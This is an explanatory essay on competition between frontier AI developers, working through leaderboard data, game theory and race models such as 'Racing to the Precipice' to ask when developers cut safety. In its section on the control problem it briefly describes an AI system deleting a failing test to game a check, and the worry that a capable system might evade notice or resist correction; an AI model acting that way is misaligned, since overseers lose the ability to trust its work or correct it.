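# Competition and coordination between AI developers, and whether safety measures should be designed for a race

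## What is a race between AI developers, and what would coordination mean?

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, compete to build the most capable AI, and both governments see the outcome as a matter of national power. AI safety researchers worry about this competition because safety work takes time and money, so a careful developer may lose to a less careful rival. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count race dynamics among their "risk amplifiers", conditions that make every other danger from AI more likely and more severe. They argue that competition pushes developers to deploy systems before testing them adequately. They also list coordination failures as an amplifier, since people can agree that a problem exists and still fail to act on it together.

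Competitors are in a race when finishing first brings a large advantage, so each gains by moving faster than the others. Two firms working towards the same patent are an example. Two restaurants on the same street compete without being in a race, because both can do well for decades.

### Who the competitors are and how close they are

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 the leaders are three American companies, OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are close enough behind to beat at least one of them on some tests. The best-known Chinese developers are Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

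The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

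That figure appears to count models rather than companies, which makes the lead seem to pass between companies more often than it does. In Epoch AI's list of record holders, OpenAI's o3 took first place from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, and the next model on the list is o3-pro, also from OpenAI. Globaia, a website that redraws the index, counts 12 handovers between companies since March 2023. The count is undated, but if it is about right, a company holds the lead on average for closer to three months than seven weeks.

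The race continued at the same pace in the autumn of 2026. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 166, was closer to the lead than any Gemini model since February. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), all three companies released new flagships within ten days of each other.

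Which developer leads also depends on the measure. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google first on a different general index. The same model came three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 at coding and trailed models from xAI, Meta and Moonshot on a test of office work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 then beat both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on a programming test but lost to Carbon on a test of business workflows. In blind votes by users in mid-November, tabulated in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's best model had 1526 points and the best Chinese model 1487. Under the standard Elo formula, that 39-point gap means users would prefer the Google model's answer about 56% of the time. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, called GPT-6.2 Astra the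 latest frontier model but still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5, because the newer system had become less useful in many ways.

Small leads on the index are somewhat unreliable. In Epoch AI's table for June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 points and Claude Fable 5 has 161.0, with uncertainty ranges about ten points wide. Epoch AI also cautions that new results can shift scores and that developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

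Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, complicate any agreement to slow down, because a promise among the leading companies does not bind someone who already has a copy. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points. But it also estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Mantell and Stewart put the lag in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months, so four months is probably too low.

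Chinese developers trail the American companies by more than the American companies trail one another. Every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Before the autumn releases, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier. Hardware is one likely reason. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

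These gaps determine whether a company that delays a model for safety loses its lead. An American company that holds a model back for two months of extra testing can easily lose first place to another American company, but on the averages above, it would not lose first place to a Chinese one.

### What safety costs, and who bears the danger

The control problem is the technical problem of making a very capable AI system do what its developers intend. Suppose a company tells a programming system to get rid of a failing test, meaning that it should fix the fault, and the system deletes the test. The system has followed the instruction without doing what the company wanted. Grey and Segerie call this specification gaming and treat it as a form of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that differ from what people intended. With today's systems, a programmer can often notice the mistake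 and restore the test. The worry is that a far more capable system could act against its developers' intentions without anyone noticing in time, or could prevent people from correcting it.

Making an AI system safe usually takes extra money or time, or lowers its performance. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, calls this the alignment tax and defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. If a developer spends three extra weeks on testing, and a model typically leads the field for seven weeks, the tax is almost half of the model's time in the lead.

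Anthropic's products offer a similar but not identical case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Such safeguards sometimes block legitimate requests, which annoys paying customers. Anthropic claims, in figures reported by TecAdmin, that Fable 5.2 makes about 55% fewer of these mistakes than its predecessor. Because these safeguards restrict the user and don't address the model's own aims, the looser term "safety tax" suits them better.

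The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose scheme the EA Forum summarises, distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or by arranging for a whole group to do so. The other is to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. For example, a developer reduces the tax by wrongly blocking fewer requests. A rule that every developer must test for three weeks does not reduce the tax, but no developer falls behind by complying, because the others must comply too.

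A hazard is the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet, and exposure is the length of time the hazard lasts. At a constant hazard of 2% a year, the chance of getting through ten years is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. If the hazard doubles to 4% and the exposure halves to five years, the chance is still about 82%. Faster development therefore increases the total danger only when it raises the hazard by a larger factor than it shortens the exposure. This could happen, for example, because safety research needs a certain number of years however fast capability grows.

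An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides, as when a factory's waste kills the fish in other people's water. A hazard externality is the danger that one developer's speed creates for others, which the developer therefore ignores. Suppose moving faster this year earns a company 1 unit of profit and adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster. The disaster would cost the world 1,000 units, of which 20 would fall on the company. The expected cost to everyone is 10 units, but the company's share is only 0.2, which is less than its profit, so a company that considers only its own gains and losses will speed up even if it is neither reckless nor misinformed.

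### Two games that look alike

Game theory describes how rivals affect each other's choices. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Driving on the left in Britain is an example, because a driver who switches sides alone is worse off. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the parties.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or hasty. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

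The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being hasty. If B is hasty, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being hasty. A therefore does better by being hasty whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up hasty and get 2 each, which is the only Nash equilibrium, even though each would get 3 if both were careful.

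Now change the top row and the left column a little, and the result is an assurance game:

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A is hasty** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A still does better by hurrying if its rival hurries, getting 2 instead of 1. But if its rival is careful, A now gets 4 by being careful too and only 3 by hurrying. A developer might have these payoffs if it thought that winning by cutting corners carried a serious risk of disaster for itself. There are two Nash equilibria, one in which both developers are careful and one in which both hurry, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

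Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. In the assurance game, A's expected payoff is 1 + 3*p* from care and 2 + *p* from haste, so care is better once *p* exceeds one half. Good evidence about B's conduct can therefore change what A does. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's expected payoff is 1 + 2*p* from care and 2 + 2*p* from haste. Haste is better by exactly 1 whatever *p* is, so A has reason to hurry even when certain that B will be careful.

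The remedy for the prisoner's dilemma is enforcement. If a regulator fines hasty developers more than 1, each developer does better by being careful, whether its rival is careful or hasty. Lost sales or legal liability would also work if they are large enough and hard to escape.

Trust also becomes harder to sustain as the number of developers grows. Suppose A faces four rivals in an assurance game, and a single hasty rival would spoil the benefits of care. If A judges each rival independently, it must be about 84% confident that each one will be careful before the chance that all four are careful reaches 50%.

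Real developers don't know their payoffs precisely, and their payoffs may differ. If A has the payoffs of the assurance game and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma, B will be hasty regardless, and A, foreseeing this, will be hasty too. A single competitor who thinks the danger is exaggerated can be enough to make others hasty, even if they take the danger seriously. So it matters a good deal whether developers disagree about the size of the risk or only doubt each other's promises.

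### Companies, states and forms of coordination

Companies compete for customers, staff and investment. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as fighting for market dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. As a warning, it cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. States compete for even higher stakes, namely military and economic power.

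The two contests also differ in what can restrain them. Companies in one country share a government and courts, so a legislature can impose the fine that changes a prisoner's dilemma into a game with a better outcome. No body has comparable authority over the United States and China. The contests are linked, too, since a government may decline to restrain its own companies because it fears the other state. Homeland Security News Wire notes that Donald Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for this reason.

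Coordination means any arrangement, agreed or imposed, that makes rivals' choices about speed or safety depend on one another. The loosest form is an informal norm, such as an expectation that companies publish safety test results with each new model. A company that breaks the norm risks little more than embarrassment. A written promise is firmer, but it may be a rival-dependent commitment, which a developer keeps only if its competitors act in stated ways, such as "We will delay this release unless a competitor ships something similar."

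Companies can also let outsiders check on them. An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. In the assurance game, the evaluator provides evidence about *p*. This helps when mistrust is the obstacle, but it does little in a prisoner's dilemma unless it comes with some penalty.

The tightest form of coordination is a common rule that binds every developer to the same limit. This would normally be a law within a country and a treaty between countries. The rule might require a minimum amount of testing, or it might limit the speed of development directly. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping that growth permanently. The heads of several leading companies endorsed the idea in September 2026. A common rule still needs someone to detect and punish violations,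 at least if the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

People disagree about whether safety work should account for competition from the start. Some think rivals will race whatever anyone recommends, so safety measures should be designed from the outset to be cheap and fast enough for a developer under pressure to use. Others would work on the control problem first and deal with the behaviour of rival groups afterwards, because they think nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system safe, even with unlimited time and money.

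## Why would a race lead developers to take fewer precautions?

In the two games above, a developer could only be careful or hasty, but real developers can give up precautions a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models the choice of how careful to be. Theorists still extend or dispute the model, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

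### How the model works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources. This capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.

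If the winning team chose safety level *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Suppose team A has capability 1.2 and chooses safety of 0.9, while team B has capability 0.8 and chooses 0.4. A scores 0.3 (1.2 − 0.9) and B scores 0.4 (0.8 − 0.4), so the less capable and less cautious team wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

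The maximum capability µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that goes from complete safety to no precautions gains 1 point. If µ is 10, that is a small advantage, because capabilities vary over a range of ten points. If µ is 0.1, a weak team can overtake a strong and careful one by taking slightly fewer precautions. Most of the examples below use µ = 1.5, so abandoning all precautions gains a team the equivalent of two-thirds of the capability range.

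### When no team knows how capable it is

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Frontier developers now know considerably more, since they can compare their models on public tests.

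Suppose every team chooses the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, it beats any rival that was ahead by less than ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected gain from the cut is ε*se*/µ.

The cut also has a cost, because the team might have won anyway and would now win with a more dangerous AI. It wins with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The teams are in equilibrium when the gain equals the loss:

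*s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, a team that starts from complete safety and cuts 0.01 gains about 0.0067 from its better chance of winning and loses 0.005 from the added risk of disaster, so it benefits from the cut. At *s* = 0.75, the gain has also fallen to 0.005, so the teams stop cutting, and the risk of disaster is 0.25. With five teams, the same cut improves a team's chance of winning by just as much, but the expected loss is smaller because the team has only a one-in-five chance of being the winner whose AI is now less safe. The teams therefore keep cutting until *s* falls to 0.3, where the risk of disaster is 0.70.

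Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could ratchet down their precautions, with each team responding to the others' cuts by making a further cut. In the two-team example, a team facing a completely safe rival does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.90. This raises its expected payoff from 0.500 to 0.508 and lowers the rival's to 0.437. The rival's best response is then 0.84, the first team's best response to that is 0.81, and both approach 0.75. At that level, each team's expected payoff is 0.375, down from 0.5 when both were completely safe. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both teams end up worse off even though each chose its best response at every step.

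### When teams know their own capability or everyone's

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. Stronger teams choose more safety, and the most capable team always wins. A team with capability *x* therefore wins if all *n* − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (*x*/µ) to the power *n* − 1. Lowering safety by ε is as good as having extra capability of ε/(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Setting the gain from a small cut equal to the loss, as before, gives *se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′). The solution is:

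*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

A team whose capability is at least *en* − *e* + 1 chooses complete safety. On average, the best of *n* teams has a capability of *n*µ/(*n* + 1). As long as µ is no greater than *en* − *e* + 1, the risk of disaster is therefore:

1 − *n*µ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)]

In the two-team example with *e* = 1, each team chooses safety *s* = *x*/2, where *x* is its capability. The winner's capability is 1 on average, so its average safety is 0.5 and the risk is 0.50, double the risk when nobody knows anything. Even a team with the maximum capability of 1.5 chooses safety of only 0.75, the level every team chose when nobody knew anything, and weaker teams choose less. A team's precautions only matter if it wins. A weak team knows it will probably lose, so it has little reason to be careful, and stronger teams have to cut their safety to stay ahead of it.

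If everyone's capability is public, only the two strongest teams matter. Let Δ (delta) be the leader's margin over the runner-up in capability. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking doesn't pay if *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses:

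*s* = Δ/*e*

If the leader's margin, Δ, is at least as large as the enmity, *e*, the leader can be completely safe. With a margin of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses safety of 0.4. The runner-up could overtake by lowering its own safety to 0.2, but its payoff would be 0.2, the same as it gets by letting the leader win (half of 0.4).

Δ can be thought of as the leader's head start divided by the delay that full precautions would cause. If full precautions took twelve weeks and the leader were seven weeks ahead, which is about the median lead at the frontier, Δ would be 0.58. The leader would take 58% of full precautions if *e* were 1, and all of them if *e* were 0.58 or less.

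The average margin between the top two teams is µ/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks as more teams join. If µ is less than *e*, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)]. If µ is larger, the leader is sometimes far enough ahead to be completely safe. A larger margin then adds no safety, so the formula includes an extra correction term, (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/[*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*].

The formulas give these risks of disaster at µ = 1.5:

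| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, *e* = 1** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| **5 teams, *e* = 1** | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **2 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| **5 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

These numbers are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of µ or *e*. They are useful for comparing one situation with another.

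### What makes the race more or less dangerous

Risk falls as µ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, rises. When µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change µ, because it depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour lines of research in which recklessness gives little advantage.

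This may be too pessimistic, because reducing the alignment tax has the same effect as raising µ. If complete safety lowered a team's score by half a point instead of a whole one, the score would be *c* − *s*/2. Doubling every score does not change who wins, so halving the tax is equivalent to doubling µ. For five teams with *e* = 1, this would lower the risk from 0.70 to 0.40 if no team knew any capability, and from 0.75 to 0.54 if all capabilities were public. That is a large improvement, but the remaining risk is still terrible.

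Lower enmity also makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues propose reducing it by building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a financial method, the windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Losing then matters less, because the winner keeps less and the losers approve of at least some of the donations.

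Bova and colleagues show that a promise by the winner to donate a share τ of its profits is equivalent to multiplying the enmity *e* by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*), where *d* is how bad the teams consider the donations, on the same scale as enmity. If the winner gives away half and *d* is 0.4, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625. With two teams and public capabilities, the risk then drops from 0.52 to 0.36. However, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a company with such profits might be powerful enough to break its promise.

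If the disaster is human extinction, *e* = 1 is hard to believe for a company, since its managers would have to think a competitor's success as bad as everyone's death. Higher enmity is more plausible if the disaster is milder, because losing the race is then worse by comparison, or if the contest is between hostile states. But even low enmity can still leave a risk of disaster. With five teams, µ = 1.5 and *e* = 0.1, the risk is 0 if no team knows any capability, 0.12 if each knows only its own, and 0.15 if everyone knows everyone's.

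Adding teams usually raises the risk. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each is less likely to be the one whose recklessness matters. If all capabilities are public, adding teams brings the top two closer together in capability. But if each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and the best of a larger group is less likely to be weak. At *e* = 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ exceeds about 3.8. At µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

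This exception matters little in practice. At µ = 3.8, the risk is about 5% with either number of teams, so extra teams help only where the danger is already fairly low. At µ = 1.5, where the danger is serious, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 33% to 58%.

A newer model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports the general rule. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of those resources into speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives.

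Mergers might also help because a merged team would be more capable, so it could take more precautions without losing its lead. One participant pointed this out in *AI arms race*, a 2017 LessWrong discussion of the Armstrong paper. The paper leaves out this effect because, in its model, a team's capability does not depend on the number of teams.

The most surprising result is the effect of information. Complete ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than the alternatives, but the table shows that at *e* = 0.5, making every team's capability public is slightly safer than letting each team know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the paper, but their abstract overstates the result by saying that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities.

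Whether public or private information is safer also depends on µ. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, public information is safer until µ reaches about 1.67, and private information is safer above that. This is because a high risk requires every team to be weak when capabilities are private, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows, whereas it only requires the top two teams to be close when capabilities are public. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in a related model of military technology that public information is less risky than private information, because rivals sometimes learn that they are far apart and compete less. The model therefore gives only weak support for keeping developers ignorant of one another's progress.

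### Which assumptions matter

The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), adds that the results are a guide to making AI safer only if they also hold in more realistic models. Several of the model's simplifications are doubtful, and not all of them exaggerate the danger of the race.

The model has a single race, and everything depends on who finishes first. Frontier developers have instead repeatedly taken the lead from one another and sold products along the way. A participant in *AI arms race* argued that having the best system at each stage is valuable in itself, so companies don't only compete to finish. In a related objection reproduced in the forum post *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage noted that many proposals in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* assume fast progress and make less sense if building AI is "a long and incremental slog". If no single victory is decisive,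 losing one round matters less, which in the model means lower enmity. But a developer then faces the temptation to cut corners with every release.

Each team also chooses its safety level once, without seeing what the others choose. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that the model therefore leaves out how teams observe and respond to rivals. A team that could see a competitor slow down might slow down too, but the model cannot represent that.

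In the model, a team also cannot change its mind about the danger. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that a developer might become much more careful once its leaders believed their current work could kill huge numbers of people. That would weaken the claim that teams are more dangerous when they know their own capability, because the same knowledge might frighten them. The objection seems right but incomplete, because a frightened team still has to worry about rivals who are not frightened.

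The assumption that precautions only slow a developer down is probably least realistic for ordinary products, because a company that sells unsafe products can lose its customers. *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) include this risk in models of a race with many rounds, in which teams earn money from intermediate products and share the market in proportion to their speed. In each round, outsiders may discover that a team has skipped precautions, in which case nobody uses its products and it earns nothing.

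Suppose skipping precautions doubles a team's speed. Against one careful rival, it would have two-thirds of the market instead of half. A 25% chance of being exposed and losing that share would bring its expected share back to half. Above 25%, the team would earn less in that round than if it had been careful, if precautions cost nothing. A large enough prize at the end of the race could still make skipping them worthwhile.

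Some precautions may even speed a developer up. A third participant in *AI arms race* observed that a computer system in which useless or malicious programs thrive isn't much use, so developers must solve some control problems to have a working product. The variable *s* is best understood as the precautions that remain after a company has done everything its customers would pay for. These are likely to include precautions against the most serious dangers, which customers may not notice in the products they buy today.

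The 2013 model also leaves out time. A given level of safety always requires the same sacrifice from a team, and nobody learns how to reduce it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that the level of capability that is safe to build rises steadily over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that safety research accumulates knowledge, and in its illustrative figures a year of research reduces the hazard at every later level of capability by nearly two-thirds. If these assumptions are roughly right, a race does harm that the 2013 model misses, because even developers who keep all their usual precautions reach dangerous capabilities before the safety research is ready.

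The model also understates the danger because it allows only the winner to cause a disaster. In Gan's model, any developer can cause a catastrophe, and in the cases he calculates, adding developers raises the total risk even if each one slows down. This further weakens the exception in which more teams are safer, which holds only if losing teams are harmless no matter how reckless they are.

Racing is more attractive because the disaster harms every team equally, so a team cannot protect itself by letting a rival win. Suppose instead that a failed AI ruined only the team that built it and left each rival with 1 − *e*, the same payoff as if that team had succeeded. If no team knew any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety would be 1 − *e* + µ/*n*, up to a maximum of 1. For five teams with *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1.5, this is 0.8 instead of 0.6, so the risk is half as large.

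Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more extreme conclusion. Once the market in their model passes a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. In University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that stayed out would still suffer if another firm's AGI caused a catastrophe. Racing at an expected loss cannot occur in the 2013 model, because some team always builds the AI and payoffs never fall below zero.

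Finally, the model has no government. One participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed adding a regulator, and the simplest version is a minimum level of safety. Without a rule, five teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5 who don't know any team's capability choose a safety level of 0.3, and each expects a payoff of 0.06. If a regulator required 0.9, every team would choose exactly 0.9 and expect 0.18. All five would therefore vote for the rule, although each would choose a lower level of safety if it could break the rule.

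A rule that required complete safety from only four of the five teams would still help. The fifth team would choose a safety level of about 0.65 and win 43% of the time. The risk of disaster would be about 0.15, compared with 0.70 in the unregulated race. Each of the four regulated teams would expect a payoff of 0.14, more than twice what it would get without the rule. The exempt team would expect 0.28, so every team would want to be the exempt one.

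## When would rival companies hold back without being forced to?

Real companies, unlike the teams in the 2013 model, can watch one another's releases and change speed at any time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would keep AI research to a safe pace without government intervention.

### Two companies that can respond to each other

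Each company in the model chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research and other preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, the threshold advances half as far in a year as a company at full speed.

There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both companies face a risk of disaster, and that risk may grow as capability gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. A system already above the threshold remains dangerous during a pause until safety catches up.

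A company's own development raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's development lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more if both advance equally. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a company develops at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races to catch up, while a company that is ahead eventually holds back until its rival catches up, unless safety is so far behind that waiting isn't worthwhile. Two companies that are level race until they reach the threshold, then advance at speed *g*, the same speed as safety. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause.

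### How dangerous AI must be before the companies slow down

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ (lambda). Both companies start exactly on the threshold, each with a profit of 1 a year. If both pace, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) without any danger, and the discounted value of each company's future profits is:

1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)]

If both race, their profits grow faster, at rate α − β. But they may lose everything at any moment, which lowers the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would:

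1/[*r* + λ − (α − β)]

Pacing is worth more than racing to both companies if the hazard λ is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β). For example, if *g* = 0.5, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and *r* = 0.3, with time in years, the threshold is 0.10. At a hazard of 0.15, pacing is worth five years of current profit to each company and racing is worth four.

However, racing remains an equilibrium above a hazard of 0.10, up to (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.25 in the example. The two formulas compare both companies pacing with both racing, and neither company can choose between those outcomes alone. A company that slows from full speed to *g* gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth. It gets (1 − *g*)β back if its rival slows too, because the rival then takes less of its business, but it gets nothing back if the rival keeps racing.

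| Hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.10 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.10 to 0.25 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 0.25 | Only pacing |

If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the growing hazard.

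The middle region resembles the assurance game. Both companies would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, which is 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the start, so a fairly small reward or penalty would be enough to make slowing down its better option.

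The lowest hazard region is still dangerous for everyone else. At a hazard of 0.09 in the example, racing is worth 5.26 years of profit to each company and pacing is worth 5, a difference of about three months' profit. The companies therefore race, although the chance of a disaster within ten years is 59%. They do so because they count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if companies took any wider losses into account.

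Companies already above the threshold may also be too late to pause. With a hazard of 0.15 and the other numbers unchanged, two evenly matched companies will pause only if safety can catch up within about a year. If the wait is longer, both do better by continuing to race, because they would lose growth by pausing and still be exposed to the danger while they waited. An agreement to pace would therefore be easier to reach before capability is far ahead of safety.

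Faster safety research makes AI safer and also helps companies hold back. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.04 and 0.10, so at a hazard of 0.15 only pacing is an equilibrium. Companies have less to gain from racing when the safe speed is close to full speed. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at nearly full speed. This is because racing companies stay close to the threshold for a long time and face little danger there.

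### What threats can and cannot do

So far the companies have responded only to their current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also let them respond to past behaviour. A company can then threaten to race forever if its rival ever departs from the agreed pace. As long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth more to both companies than racing. In the example, the threat works at a hazard of 0.15 but not at 0.05, because it cannot deter a company that prefers racing.

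The threat also depends on companies seeing what their rivals do, so pacing can be harder to sustain when they discover each other's progress late.

Even successful cooperation may not be safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that in part of the middle region, companies can earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing. The example with a hazard of 0.15 meets their conditions. Two companies that trusted each other completely might therefore agree to accept some danger, because they would be maximising their joint profits rather than safety.

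### How much faster do racing companies go?

The examples above use invented values for the hazard. Gan instead bases a scenario on figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates how much faster companies would develop AI in a race than under a common rule.

The scenario covers a dangerous "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose a share of their computing power to spend on capability research and keep that share for the whole period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

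In the race, each company spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The common rule, which sets the same share for all three companies to maximise their combined payoff, lowers the share to 0.06%, lengthens the period to 69 months, and reduces the probability of catastrophe to about 6%.

Cutting research by a factor of more than 800 makes the period only about four times as long because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do. After 69 months, each company has nearly 3,000 times as much as it started with. In reality, companies that had almost stopped improving their models would probably struggle to pay for that growth. A rule that could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months would set the share at 7.7% and leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. Those figures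 are probably a better guide to what a real rule might achieve, though they come from the same scenario.

### The contest and the hazard externality

The companies go faster than the common rule would allow for two reasons. Each is more likely to win the commercial prize if it finishes early, and each ignores the danger its speed creates for its rivals (the hazard externality).

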